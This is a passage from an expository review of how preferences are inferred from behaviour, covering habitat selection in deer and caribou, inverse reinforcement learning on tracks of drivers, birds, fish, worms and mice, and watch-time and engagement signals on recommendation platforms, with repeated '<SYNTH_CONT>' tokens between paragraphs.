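| Mature open forest | 13.4% | 10.8% | 0.14 |
| Meadow | 1.6% | 3.3% | 0.29 |

Meadow ranked last by area but first by selection, and the breeding records support the selection ranking. Females with some meadow in their home range raised an average of 9.7 fawns past weaning over their lives, compared with 3.6 for females with none. Females that selected more strongly for thickets, which provide cover, also raised more fawns.

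The gap between 9.7 and 3.6 probably overstates the effect of meadow. In the fitted model, which holds the other recorded factors constant, raising a deer's meadow score from 0 to the average of 0.29 multiplies its expected number of fawns by about 1.5, not 2.7. Adding 13.6 metres of road per hectare (one standard deviation) also multiplies the number by about 1.5, perhaps because road verges had similar plants to the meadows. When McLoughlin and colleagues used the model to rank deer they had left out of the fitting, the typical correlation between predicted and actual rank was 0.55.

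However, the home ranges are weak evidence of what the deer preferred. Nineteen of the 77 had no meadow, despite its apparent benefits. Roe deer tend to stay close to where they were born, and McLoughlin and colleagues concede that "use" might be a better word than "selection" for how they come to have their home ranges. This tendency makes it easier to measure the value of meadow, because some deer lack it for reasons other than their own choice. The comparison is still not a randomised experiment, since mothers with good home ranges may also pass on other advantages.

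### How density changes the link

In a crowded population, a researcher might find no relationship between selection and fitness even if every animal chose well. McLoughlin, Morris and colleagues, in *Considering ecological dynamics in resource selection functions*, discuss a case in which two habitats are equally good when empty, but one deteriorates more slowly as it fills. Suppose growth per head starts at 0.4 in both and falls by 0.01 with each added animal in habitat A and by 0.02 in habitat B. If 30 animals settle freely, 20 will end up in A and 10 in B, and growth per head will be 0.2 in both.

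If the habitats have equal areas, the animals select A by two to one, but those in A do no better than those in B. The habitats are equally good when empty, and the selection reflects how many animals A can support before it becomes as poor as B. The ratio stays at two to one as the population grows, so in this case even counts at several densities wouldn't reveal that the empty habitats are equal.

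Density can also reverse the benefit of selecting a habitat. Fortin, Morris and McLoughlin (2008), in *Habitat selection and the evolution of specialists in heterogeneous environments*, simulated animals that fed either only on the richer of two foods or on both. They then fitted an equation for growth per head, their measure of fitness:

growth = 0.516 + 0.067*α* − 0.202 log *N* − 0.030*α* log *N*

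Here *N* is population density and *α* is the selection coefficient for the richer food, set to 1 for specialists and 0 for generalists. The specialists' advantage is 0.067 − 0.030 log *N*, which is positive at low density and reaches zero when *N* is about 9.3. In the simulation itself, the advantage switched to generalists at a density of about 8.4. When there was less competition for the richer food, specialists kept their advantage at every density the population reached.

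Red deer on the Scottish island of Rum showed a similar switch. Females that specialised on the best grassland had the highest fitness when the population was small, but less specialised females did better when it was large. The deer also became less specialised as their numbers grew. An analyst who estimated the value of grassland from the low-density data would overestimate the benefit of selecting it when the population was large.

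In *The adaptive value of density-dependent habitat specialization and social network centrality*, Webber, Laforge and colleagues (2024) followed 127 female caribou in six Newfoundland herds over seven years and recorded whether their calves survived. At high density, habitat specialists bred more successfully than generalists. The specialists were also less social, which may have helped them avoid competition.

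The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because the studies define specialists differently. The red deer specialists concentrated on grassland, the habitat that other deer also wanted. Webber and colleagues measured specialization in caribou by how far each animal's habitat use differed from the population's. Most caribou strongly selected lichen, so the specialists were mainly animals that favoured something else. In both species, the females that bred best at high density may have been those that relied less on the most contested habitat.

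## Rewards inferred from recorded movements of animals and people

Counting fawns or fledglings can take years, while a GPS tag produces a track within days. Several research groups have therefore used inverse reinforcement learning to infer from recorded movements what animals and people want. They often check the inferred reward by using it to predict journeys that were not used to fit it. A reward can pass this check and still be wrong, because different rewards can predict the same journeys.

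### Predicting drivers' and seabirds' routes

Ziebart and colleagues first applied maximum entropy IRL to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles. Each road segment was a state, and a driver could move from it to any segment it led to. The researchers inferred rewards for features such as road type and turns. Given the start and end of a new trip, the model's most likely route shared on average 79 percent of its length with the driver's actual route. A model that assumed drivers took the quickest route reached 72 percent, so the map, the destination and a preference for quick routes already accounted for most of the overlap.

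In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to a worldwide road network. Their system matched people's actual routes 16 percent more often for cars and 24 percent more often for two-wheelers than a system that used travel time and hand-set penalties. These gains are relative, so a 16 percent gain would raise a match rate of 50 percent to 58 percent. The trips came from people using the app to navigate, so their routes partly reflect the app's suggestions.

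In *Can AI predict animal movements?*, Hirakawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2018) used IRL to fill gaps in GPS tracks of streaked shearwaters, a species of seabird. They learned a reward for environmental features from the tracks, then used it to find the most likely route across each gap. A state in their model is a grid square at a particular time, and at each step the bird moves to one of the eight neighbouring squares. Including time allows the model to predict detours, because without it IRL tends to predict a straight path from one end of the gap to the other.

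Ogawa, Tamaki and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Activity Forecasting for Generating Trajectories*, compared several methods on the same data, using 43 tracks for fitting and 10 for testing. They scored each predicted path by its average distance from the real one, ignoring when the bird was at each point. Straight lines had an error of 12.2, compared with 5.3 for the method of Hirakawa and colleagues and 5.8 for an earlier version without time.

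Ogawa and colleagues' own method scored 5.1 at best, using a different definition of the reward. The older definition gave a bird the same reward for a diagonal step as for a straight one, although a diagonal step covers 1.4 times the distance, so it favoured diagonal routes. The new definition divided the reward by the distance moved. The ten test tracks show that all three methods fill gaps much better than a straight line. But the errors varied between tracks by about 3, so ten tracks are too few to show which of these rewards is closest to what the birds wanted.

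The difference between predicting a path and recovering a reward matters most when the environment changes. Suppose a commuter drives over the same bridge every day. One model assigns a reward for crossing that bridge, and another assigns a reward for a short journey. Both predict every ordinary commute correctly. If the bridge closes, the second model predicts the shortest detour, while the first predicts no preference between a short detour and a long one.

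### Rewards that absorb other errors

An inferred reward can also compensate for mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the Google Maps data wrongly marked a gated road as private, although the gate was never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model learned a large reward for that stretch, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. This improved the route predictions, but the large reward presumably didn't reflect any preference for the gate.

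Coarse map categories cause a similar problem. In *Trajectories Prediction of the Black-Tailed Gull Using the Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Takemura, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) inferred rewards for 12 types of land use from the tracks of gulls nesting on a Japanese island. The gulls seemed to favour "sea" and "other land", a category that includes ports, artificial land and stadiums. An earlier study found that gulls from this colony eat anchovies at sea, insects in rice fields and waste from fish markets. The reward for "other land" might therefore reflect the fish markets, or just land the gulls crossed on the way to food. Takemura and colleagues say they need more detailed categories to tell which.

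#### What the guppies' headings show

The assumed dynamics can affect the inferred rewards even more. Schafer and colleagues studied 26 groups of ten guppies, which experimenters had released in one corner of a tank with a shaded shelter in the opposite corner. A camera recorded their positions ten times a second. Each fish's state consisted of two angles, measured from its heading to the group's average heading and to the direction of the shelter. The inferred reward was highest when a fish was aligned with the group, and it fell less sharply as the fish turned away from the shelter than as it turned away from the group's heading. The researchers concluded that guppies value moving together more than heading for shelter.

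They used a linearly solvable model. For its passive dynamics, the fish's movement without any preferences, they first assumed that every pair of angles was equally likely at the next frame, whatever the fish was doing now. The model then gives the chance of moving to state *j* as

exp(−*v*ⱼ) / Σ exp(−*v*ₖ)

where *v*ⱼ is the total expected cost from state *j* onward and the sum covers all states. The current state doesn't appear in this formula. Apart from some smoothing, the best estimate of −*v*ⱼ is therefore the logarithm of how often the fish entered state *j*, plus a constant. If the fish entered one state four times as often as another, its estimated cost is lower by log 4, or about 1.4. So this analysis measures time spent, on a logarithmic scale.

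Schafer and colleagues repeated the analysis with a random walk in which each angle typically changes by about 90 degrees between frames, and got similar results. A real guppy probably turns much less than that in a tenth of a second. Both the original assumption and this one let a fish face almost any direction at the next frame, so the similar results don't show what would happen under more realistic dynamics.

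Two other features of the experiment could make the guppies look sociable. Fish that all swim towards the same shelter are aligned with one another even if they ignore each other. The group's average heading also included the heading of the fish being compared with it. If ten fish faced in random directions, each would be within 90 degrees of that average about 68 percent of the time, instead of the 50 percent expected if its own heading were left out.

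The method roughly recovered the costs the researchers had set in a simulated flock. But they knew the correct passive dynamics for that flock, and nobody knows them for the guppies.

### Inferring attraction from acceleration

In *Learning from lions*, Cobb, Markham and Roberts (2017) tried to infer what attracts an animal without relying on how long it stays in each place. They assumed that attractive places pull an animal towards them like a physical force. If a lion walks past a tree at a steady speed in a straight line, it isn't accelerating, so the method infers no attraction even if many of its recorded positions are near the tree. If the lion slows down beyond a waterhole and turns back, its acceleration points towards the water.

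The method first fits a smooth curve to the track and calculates the acceleration along it. It then extends those accelerations to the surrounding map and looks for places where they converge. In a simulation with four agents and two attractors of varying strength, it located both.

Cobb and colleagues then applied it to 200 GPS positions from one lion in Zimbabwe over nearly 12 days. Two of the strongest attractors were close to waterholes, although the model had no data on waterhole locations. This match is independent evidence, especially since Valeix and colleagues had already found that waterholes attract lions. But the lion also visited these two waterholes most, so an ordinary map of its positions would probably have highlighted them too. The positions were on average 84 minutes apart, and a lion can speed up, stop and turn many times in between. The calculated acceleration therefore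 describes bends in the fitted curve more than the lion's changes of speed.

### Worms with a preference set by the experimenter

Experimenters can set the temperature preference of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Worms raised at 20°C with plenty of food later seek out that temperature, and worms raised at it without food avoid it. For *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers put 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end and tracked them for an hour.

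The researchers defined a worm's state by the temperature it felt and how fast that temperature was changing, because a worm cannot sense its position on the plate. They assumed that a worm with no preference would keep going in roughly the same direction. They used three plates, with temperatures of 14 to 20, 17 to 23 and 20 to 26 degrees. The preferred temperature, 20 degrees, was at the warm end of the first plate, in the middle of the second and at the cold end of the third, so the researchers could not easily mistake an attraction to the edge or the middle for a preference for that temperature.

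For fed worms, the inferred desirability was highest at a steady 20 degrees. They favoured warming below 20 degrees and cooling above it, and they tended to move along lines of constant temperature. For starved worms, 20 degrees was less desirable than the temperatures around it. Worms without the nerve cells that detect temperature change favoured colder places and did not respond to whether they were warming or cooling.

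The researchers also tested the model by dividing the tracks into nine parts and predicting each from the other eight. A model that used both temperature and its rate of change predicted the worms' next states better than one that used temperature alone. To check whether the pattern was a coincidence, the researchers shuffled the temperature records 1,000 times while preserving how strongly successive readings resembled each other. The shuffled records almost never produced a pattern as strong.

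The change in the inferred strategy after starvation is better evidence than prediction alone, because the experimenters caused the change in preference. However, biologists already knew that fed worms seek 20 degrees and starved worms avoid it, because they had observed where the worms gathered. The main new finding was how the worms move to those places. The plates also contained no food, so 20 degrees was only a cue previously associated with food, like the polarised light that mayflies mistake for water.

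### Rewards that switch

A single fixed reward poorly describes an animal whose needs change. In one widely used data set, ten thirsty mice explored a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and endpoints for seven hours. A water port gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. If the reward for being at the port were constant, a mouse that had just drunk would have as much reason to be there as a thirsty one.

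*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models a mouse as switching between several rewards, which can also depend on where it has recently been. This model outperformed models without this memory. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaced the fixed window of memory with a small neural network that summarises the whole journey so far. With three rewards, the new model, PRISM, found one that led mice to the water, one that led them back to the entrance and one that spread them around the maze. The first fits the experiment, in which the mice were short of water.

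Sheng and colleagues could not tell from prediction alone how many rewards the mice had. In held-out tracks, PRISM typically gave a mouse's actual move a probability of 42 percent with one reward, 52 percent with three and 59 percent with six. They chose three partly because they could interpret those rewards. They found the same difficulty in recordings of people operating a robot arm. Four rewards matched recognisable stages such as grasping and carrying, but adding more still improved prediction by picking out brief adjustments of the gripper.

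The scores may also overstate how well PRISM forecasts. Its network uses the mouse's current move to assign the reward that best accounts for that move. If the held-out score uses the same assignments, as the formulas suggest, it partly measures how well the model fits a move that was already in its input.

A simulation with known rewards shows more directly that a method can predict movements well without inferring the rewards accurately. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that headed for a goal but became more likely to give up each time it met a barrier. PRISM predicted the agent's moves best. In their detailed results, it did not have the lowest error for both rewards, although they report that it did.

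| Model | Error in value when seeking the goal | Error in value when giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two rewards | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Model with memoryless switching, two rewards | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Simplest model, one reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

Although the simplest model could not represent giving up, it recovered the value of seeking the goal more accurately than PRISM did. In another preliminary test, a variant of PRISM predicted about as well as the original but produced reward maps that were harder to interpret.

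A model can also describe movement well even when researchers cannot calculate a reward from it. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes a method that represents behaviour as a changing mixture of reusable patterns, and applies it to mice in a maze and to freely moving mice. Converting the patterns into rewards is practical only when there is a limited set of states, as in a maze.

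Brain recordings can be used to check inferred rewards without predicting movement. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports rewards inferred from the movements of mice roaming freely in an arena with no explicit reward. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, so one accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in the other. But even a perfectly inferred reward might not match dopamine closely, because much dopamine activity seems to reflect how far a reward differs from what the animal expected.

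### Different preferences or different randomness

Two animals may take different routes because they want different things, or because they want the same thing but one pursues it less consistently. In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) try to separate these explanations using unlabelled tracks. Their model assigns each track one of several rewards and one of several "temperatures", which measure how random the animal's choices are. If two options differ in total worth by 1, an animal with a temperature of 0.54 picks the better one 86 percent of the time, while one with a temperature of 1.05 picks it 72 percent of the time.

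The researchers applied the model to 140 autumn tracks from 79 white storks tagged in southwest Germany. They divided the map into 7,893 squares 20 kilometres wide and recorded each day's movement as one of eight directions or a stay. They estimated the dynamics by pooling all the birds' movements and calculating where a stork that set off in a given direction was likely to be the next day. The rewards depended on a bird's position and whether it stayed put. A model with four rewards and three levels of randomness scored best on a statistical criterion that penalises complexity.

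| Main pattern under the reward | Tracks with low randomness | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, fairly direct | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| Southwest, with more stops | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Staying in the north | 7 | 44 | 15 |
| Farther south, into Africa | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The evidence for several levels of randomness is much stronger than the evidence for exactly four rewards. Every model with a single level of randomness scored at least 178 points worse on the criterion, but a model with three rewards and three levels was only 1.75 points worse. The two groups that headed southwest also differ greatly in randomness, so relatively few tracks help separate the effect of reward from that of randomness.

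The strength of an animal's preferences is hard to separate from the randomness of its choices, because doubling every reward and the temperature, which sets that randomness, leaves the choices unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore fix the overall size of each reward, which makes an animal with weak preferences look the same as one with strong preferences and erratic choices. The model can still separate the direction of a preference from how consistently the animal follows it.

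They prove that sufficiently long tracks identify the rewards and temperatures under these conventions, if the dynamics are known. With four rewards, three temperatures and 7,893 squares, the theorem guarantees this for tracks of at least 189,431 steps, but the stork tracks average 74 steps. Shorter tracks may be enough in practice, especially because the rewards use only five features, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

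Their simulations also show that how well a model predicts movement can reveal little about how well it recovers the reward. In one setting with tracks of 1,000 steps, the correct model had two rewards and two temperatures, and a competing model had four rewards and one temperature. The correct model recovered the rewards better, but the probability it assigned to each held-out move was typically only about 0.2 percent higher, in relative terms, than the competing model's.

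#### Why older storks stay north

The storks' ages, which do not come from the tracks, suggest that the groups reflect a real difference between birds, though not necessarily a difference in preference. Birds in the direct southwest group averaged 0.17 years old, with most of the weight on first-time migrants, while those in the northern group averaged 2.4 years. After adjusting for sex and calendar year, each extra year of age raised the probability of belonging to the northern group by about 11 percentage points.

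Zhu and colleagues offer competition as one explanation. In a study they cite, adult storks outcompeted young ones at landfills and ate nearly four times as much food in the best feeding areas. Young birds might therefore want to stay in the north just as much as adults do but be unable to get enough food there. The model uses the same dynamics for every bird and leaves out competitors, so this difference in access to food would appear as a difference in reward.

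Storks that moved more randomly also tended to be farther ahead on migration. Zhu and colleagues suggest that birds at the front search for rising air and the others follow. But the supporting research is about how storks circle within columns of rising air, which these tracks can't show because they have only one position a day.

A stork that seems to move at random may be responding to something the observer couldn't see, such as wind or the sight of other birds, just as the deer responded to the smell of wolves. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this idea with simulated travellers who twice go left or right depending on a context missing from the record. The method adjusts a shared reward for each track, and this produced a distinct pattern for each of the four combinations of choices.

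### Which rewards had an independent test

Few of these studies could check a reward against anything except more movement of the same kind.

| Animals | Prediction of held-out real tracks | Changed environment | Evidence beyond the tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shearwaters | Yes | No | None |
| Guppies | No | No | None |
| Lion | No | No | Map of waterholes |
| Worms | Yes | Three gradients, none held back as a test | Feeding and nerve-cell experiments |
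| Mice in the labyrinth | Yes | No | Known thirst and position of the water |
| Storks | No, only in simulation | No | Age and position relative to other birds |

The worm data would allow a stricter test without a new experiment. Researchers could infer the reward from two of the plates and predict where worms would go on the third. In the labyrinth, they could move the water port and let the mice find it again. A reward for water would then predict that the mice go to the new location, while a reward for the old corridor would predict that they return to the old one, which no longer has water. Routing companies could infer rewards using only trips made before a road closure, then check whether those rewards predict the detours people took.

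## Time-spent data from recommendation platforms

Video apps and social media feeds infer preferences from far larger records than any animal-tracking study. They log clicks, dwell time (how long a user lingers on a post or page) and watch time, and use them to decide what to show next. Twitter's 2023 algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on one for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). Watch time is especially useful to video platforms because every view produces some, while few views produce a like or a comment.

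Interpreting these logs is a use-availability problem, with watch time as use and exposure as availability. The platform controls exposure and usually shows users items it predicts they will watch.

### Counting watches per showing

Suppose a platform showed video A 1,000 times and users watched it 100 times. It showed video B 100 times and users watched it 30 times. A got more than three times as many watches as B, but users watched A on 10 percent of showings and B on 30 percent. Dividing A's share of watches (77 percent) by its share of showings (91 percent) gives a selection ratio of 0.85. B's ratio is 2.54, three times as high.

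Whether the counts show that users in general would prefer B depends on who saw it. Say the app has 1,000 users, and it showed A to all of them and B to 100. If it chose those 100 at random, about 300 users would have watched B had everyone seen it. But the app could have recorded the same counts if B were a cooking video shown only to its 100 keenest cooks. If 2 percent of the other 900 users would have watched it, B's total had everyone seen it would have been 30 + 18, or 48, less than half of A's.

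### Weighting by the chance of exposure

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this kind of targeting. The propensity, *P*, is the probability that the log contains a particular user's response to a particular item. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug, since in both cases researchers see the outcome only for people who received it. To estimate the average outcome over all *N* pairs of users and items, they calculate

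estimate = (1/*N*) Σ outcome/*P*

where the sum covers only the observed pairs. A response with a 10 percent chance of being in the log counts ten times when it is there, so on average it contributes the right amount.

If the app showed the cooking video to each keen cook with probability 0.9 and to everyone else with probability 0.1, about 90 cooks would see it and 27 would watch. About 90 other users would also see it, and on average 1.8 of them would watch. Users would therefore watch the video in 16 percent of showings, still higher than A's 10 percent. Dividing each group's watches by its probability of being shown the video gives 27/0.9 + 1.8/0.1, or 48 watches among 1,000 users, which is correct.

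Like the selection ratio, propensity weighting divides use by availability, but it does so separately for each user and item rather than once for a whole habitat. Ecologists also use propensity weights to correct for GPS fixes lost under trees.

Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on a set of film ratings whose gaps they had filled in by computer, so they knew every user's rating of every film. They revealed about 5 percent of the ratings, mostly high ones, because people tend to watch and rate films they like. They then evaluated two prediction systems. The first predicted five stars for some films whose true rating was one, and the second predicted five stars for the same number of films whose true rating was four. The first system's average error was 0.102 stars and the second's was 0.026. When calculated from the revealed ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse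 system looked much better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors almost exactly.

They also trained a system on ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen for themselves, then tested it on ratings of randomly chosen songs. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a similar test with shoppers rating coats, the error fell from 1.20 to 1.09. Random selection makes these good tests because they measure how much people like things they didn't choose to look at. But both tests used star ratings, which are better evidence of liking than watch time is.

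#### Items the platform never showed

The method fails when the propensity is zero. If the app had shown the cooking video only to keen cooks, the weighted count would be 27/0.9, or 30 watches. Dividing by all 1,000 users gives 3 percent, which is correct only if nobody else would have watched. Dividing by the 100 cooks gives 30 percent, which is correct only if everyone else would have watched at the same rate. The true figure is 4.8 percent, but it can't be calculated from the log, which has no data on the other 900 users. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem with states an agent never visits.

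Very small propensities are almost as troublesome. If a user had a one in 1,000 chance of seeing an item, a single watch counts 1,000 times and can dominate the estimate. Analysts often cap such weights, but *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) warns that this can introduce bias. It suggests that platforms randomly choose a small fraction of what they show.

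Without random showings or a record of the platform's probabilities, analysts have to estimate the propensities. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) reports that researchers commonly calculate them from an item's popularity and that choosing suitable values remains a major challenge. An item may be popular because the platform showed it often or because people like it. A formula that attributes all popularity to exposure will undervalue items that people like.

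### Correcting for the length of a video

Even when two videos have equal exposure, their watch times can be hard to compare. A user who finishes a 20-second clip adds 20 seconds to the log, while one who gives up on a ten-minute video after a minute adds 60. Dividing watch time by length favors short videos instead, because they are easier to finish.

In *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) separate two effects of video duration on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. A longer video gives an interested user more to watch, and they want predictions to reflect that. But a platform that tries to maximise watch time also tends to show long videos too often, and they want to remove the influence of that imbalance.

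One method for predicting watch time sorts views into equal-sized groups by video length and converts each watch time into its percentile rank within its group. Watching 20 seconds of a short clip might rank at the 80th percentile, while watching 60 seconds of a long video might rank at the 20th. A model learns to predict these ranks, then converts its predictions back into seconds using the distribution of watch times in each group.

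Given two random views, the best version with 20 groups picked the longer one 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 68.4 percent for a model that predicted seconds directly. Most of the improvement came from using ranks, since a version with only one group reached 70.8 percent. In a one-day live test with 5 percent of Kuaishou's users in each condition, the new method increased total watch time by 0.75 percent over direct prediction. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly.

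Converting the ranks back into seconds makes the result less useful as a measure of preference. If the model predicts the 60th percentile for both a short clip and a long video, the long video will usually get more predicted seconds and a higher place in the feed.

#### Comparing a view with other views

Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, rank each watch time against other people's watch times for the same video and against the same user's watch times for videos of similar length. Thirty seconds may be long for someone who skips most videos but short for someone who usually watches to the end.

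On a public data set, combining the two reduced the average error in predicted watch time by 16 percent compared with direct prediction, and by 9 percent compared with Zhan and colleagues' method. In a live test, the combined method raised watch time by 0.32 percent and the number of finished videos by 1.1 percent, and reduced the skip rate by 0.9 percent.

The comparison with other viewers removes the effects of popularity as well as length, although popularity may partly reflect quality. Every video's views average about the 50th percentile by construction, whether people loved or hated it. These ranks can show who liked a video more than other viewers did, but not which of two videos people liked more. Comparing each view with the same user's other views can help with that, because a good video should rank highly for many users.

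"Debiasing" can also mean correcting a watch-time model's predictable errors. *DADF* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) does this by training a second model while leaving the existing one in place. On Kuaishou, this reduced the average error by 12.6 percent, and in three live tests it increased time spent per device by 0.2 to 0.65 percent. Yang and colleagues state that they are not estimating interest independently of duration.

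These results show that the methods predict watch time better and increase it, but they don't test whether the methods measure preference better. A model that predicts watch time more accurately will find videos that people watch for longer, whether they enjoy them or just find them hard to stop watching.

### The same users with different options

Small experiments show how much the time people spend can depend on what an app offers them. In *WATCHLENS*, Kim and Lee (2026) had 30 students use a short-video app for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The app had a home feed and a page for each video, with suggestions beside the video. The suggestions came from the current video's category for two days and from all five categories for the other two. Half the students had the same-category suggestions first. The home feed, the layout and the pool of 1,000 videos stayed the same.

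Students spent a median of 44.8 seconds on a video when the suggestions were similar and 34.0 seconds when they were varied. Median watch time per session was 54 percent higher with similar suggestions. The students' tastes presumably hadn't changed much in two days, but an observer who inferred preference from time alone would conclude that they liked the videos more when the suggestions were similar. Kim and Lee did not report which suggestions the students preferred.

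Adding recommendations does not always increase the time people spend in an app. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes a study in which people used each of several versions of a video app for a week. Median time spent was higher in the version without recommendations, where the researchers had expected it to be lower. People started more videos in a version with recommendations but spent less time on each.

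### Engagement and stated preference

To check whether engagement measures preference, researchers need evidence of preference that doesn't come from engagement, and the simplest way to get it is to ask people. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like these. They also rated the emotions in each tweet and, if it was political, its hostility towards the other side.

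| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| User wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Author seems angry | +0.47 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Political tweet is hostile to the other side | +0.24 |

Twitter's randomised experiments had found that the engagement-based timeline made people spend more time on the platform. But Milli and colleagues found that users liked its selection only slightly more overall, and liked its political tweets less. Anyone comparing the two timelines by time spent would therefore overestimate how much users preferred the engagement-based selection, and would wrongly conclude that they preferred its political tweets.

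Engagement may still contain information about preference. The recent tweets were a demanding comparison, because users had already chosen whom to follow. The study didn't measure how long each participant looked at each tweet, so it can't show how often people linger on tweets they don't want. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

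*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a way to measure both kinds of preference in the same person. Young adults scrolled through a mock feed of eight posts, then divided a fixed number of coins among types of content by how much they wanted to see each. The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave it at most one coin. This rule detects a gap in only one direction, so it would miss someone who gave most of their coins to serious news but scrolled past it.

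Researchers can also test whether engagement reflects preference by changing the feed. Northwestern University (2026) reports on an experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often. Over two months, the feed reduced users' exposure to toxic content while preserving their enjoyment of the platform. If that finding is right, high engagement with toxic posts was a poor guide to whether people would miss them.

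#### Inferring enjoyment from several signals

Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, try to infer preference on YouTube Shorts by combining watching, skipping, likes, dislikes and survey answers. Their model first predicts each signal from the video's length, the user's habits and the context of the session. It then accounts for what those predictions miss with three hidden scores for how much the user watched, how actively they responded, and whether the response was positive or negative. A like from someone who likes nearly everything is little evidence of preference because the first step already predicts it.

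YouTube ranks videos with the first and third scores. It leaves out the second because people can respond actively to a video they dislike. The model predicted likes and dislikes better than the previous system, but was slightly worse at predicting whether users would finish a video. In a 14-day live test, it increased YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 percent.

That outcome is closer to preference than watch time, but Chang and colleagues do not explain how YouTube calculates it. If the measure depends heavily on likes or survey answers, the model may have improved it partly because it was trained to predict those signals. A stronger test would be to survey a random sample of viewers about their experience and keep their answers out of the training data.

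### When impulse and considered preference conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how time spent could rise while users become worse off, even if a platform's operators want only to please them. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have wanted to stop.

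In their model, a user has a considered preference and an impulse. While the considered self is interested, each item is worth *v* on average, and the time it takes could have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing, but each item still has a probability *p* of triggering the impulse to see one more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". The expected length of a session, in items, is

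1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

and the user's expected net benefit is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants, and the second covers those watched on impulse. Watching on impulse makes the session longer but reduces the benefit.

With *v* at 1.5 and *W* at 1, four kinds of content give these results:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net benefit |
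|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.87 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third kinds of content produce sessions of the same length, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. A session with the fourth kind would leave the user worse off, so the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with no net benefit.

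Engagement isn't always misleading in this model. If content's value rises with its moreishness, making it more moreish can increase both session length and benefit, up to a point. To illustrate this, Kleinberg and colleagues contrast crisps with salad, which a host can safely refill.

The decision to visit a platform can reveal something that session length can't, because in the model the considered self makes that decision. Similarly, a mink's decision to push a weighted door was more informative than how long the mink stayed inside. Milli and colleagues mention a system that uses return visits in this way. But real people may also open an app on impulse, which the model excludes. The model also assumes that the considered preference is the real one, so it can't provide evidence for that view.

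### Problems with asking people

Surveys can also be biased, because satisfied and dissatisfied viewers may respond at different rates. Suppose 1,000 viewers are satisfied and 1,000 are not, but 2 percent of the satisfied viewers answer a survey and 1 percent of the dissatisfied viewers do. The platform gets 20 positive answers and 10 negative ones, so 67 percent of viewers seem satisfied when the true figure is 50 percent. The platform could correct this by weighting each answer by the inverse of that viewer's probability of responding, if it knew those probabilities.

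Respondents may also get tired or give answers they think the researchers want. This is partly why economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements. People may also sincerely say they want documentaries but later be glad they watched comedy.

Ranking by stated preference can also have drawbacks. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by how much the user said they wanted them, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones the algorithm chose, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed.

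Behavioural data cover almost every view and often agree with what people say. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), researchers asked people whether they were satisfied with a video. Satisfied viewers had engaged with the video more than they usually did, and dissatisfied viewers had engaged less. This supports using behaviour as evidence of satisfaction on average, but there may still be many videos that people watch for a long time and regret.

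Platforms can train a model to predict survey answers from behaviour. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many platforms already do this and that it can help retain users. Such a model can use a few thousand answers to predict responses for billions of views, but its predictions will also reflect any bias in who answered.

### When the inference changes what is available

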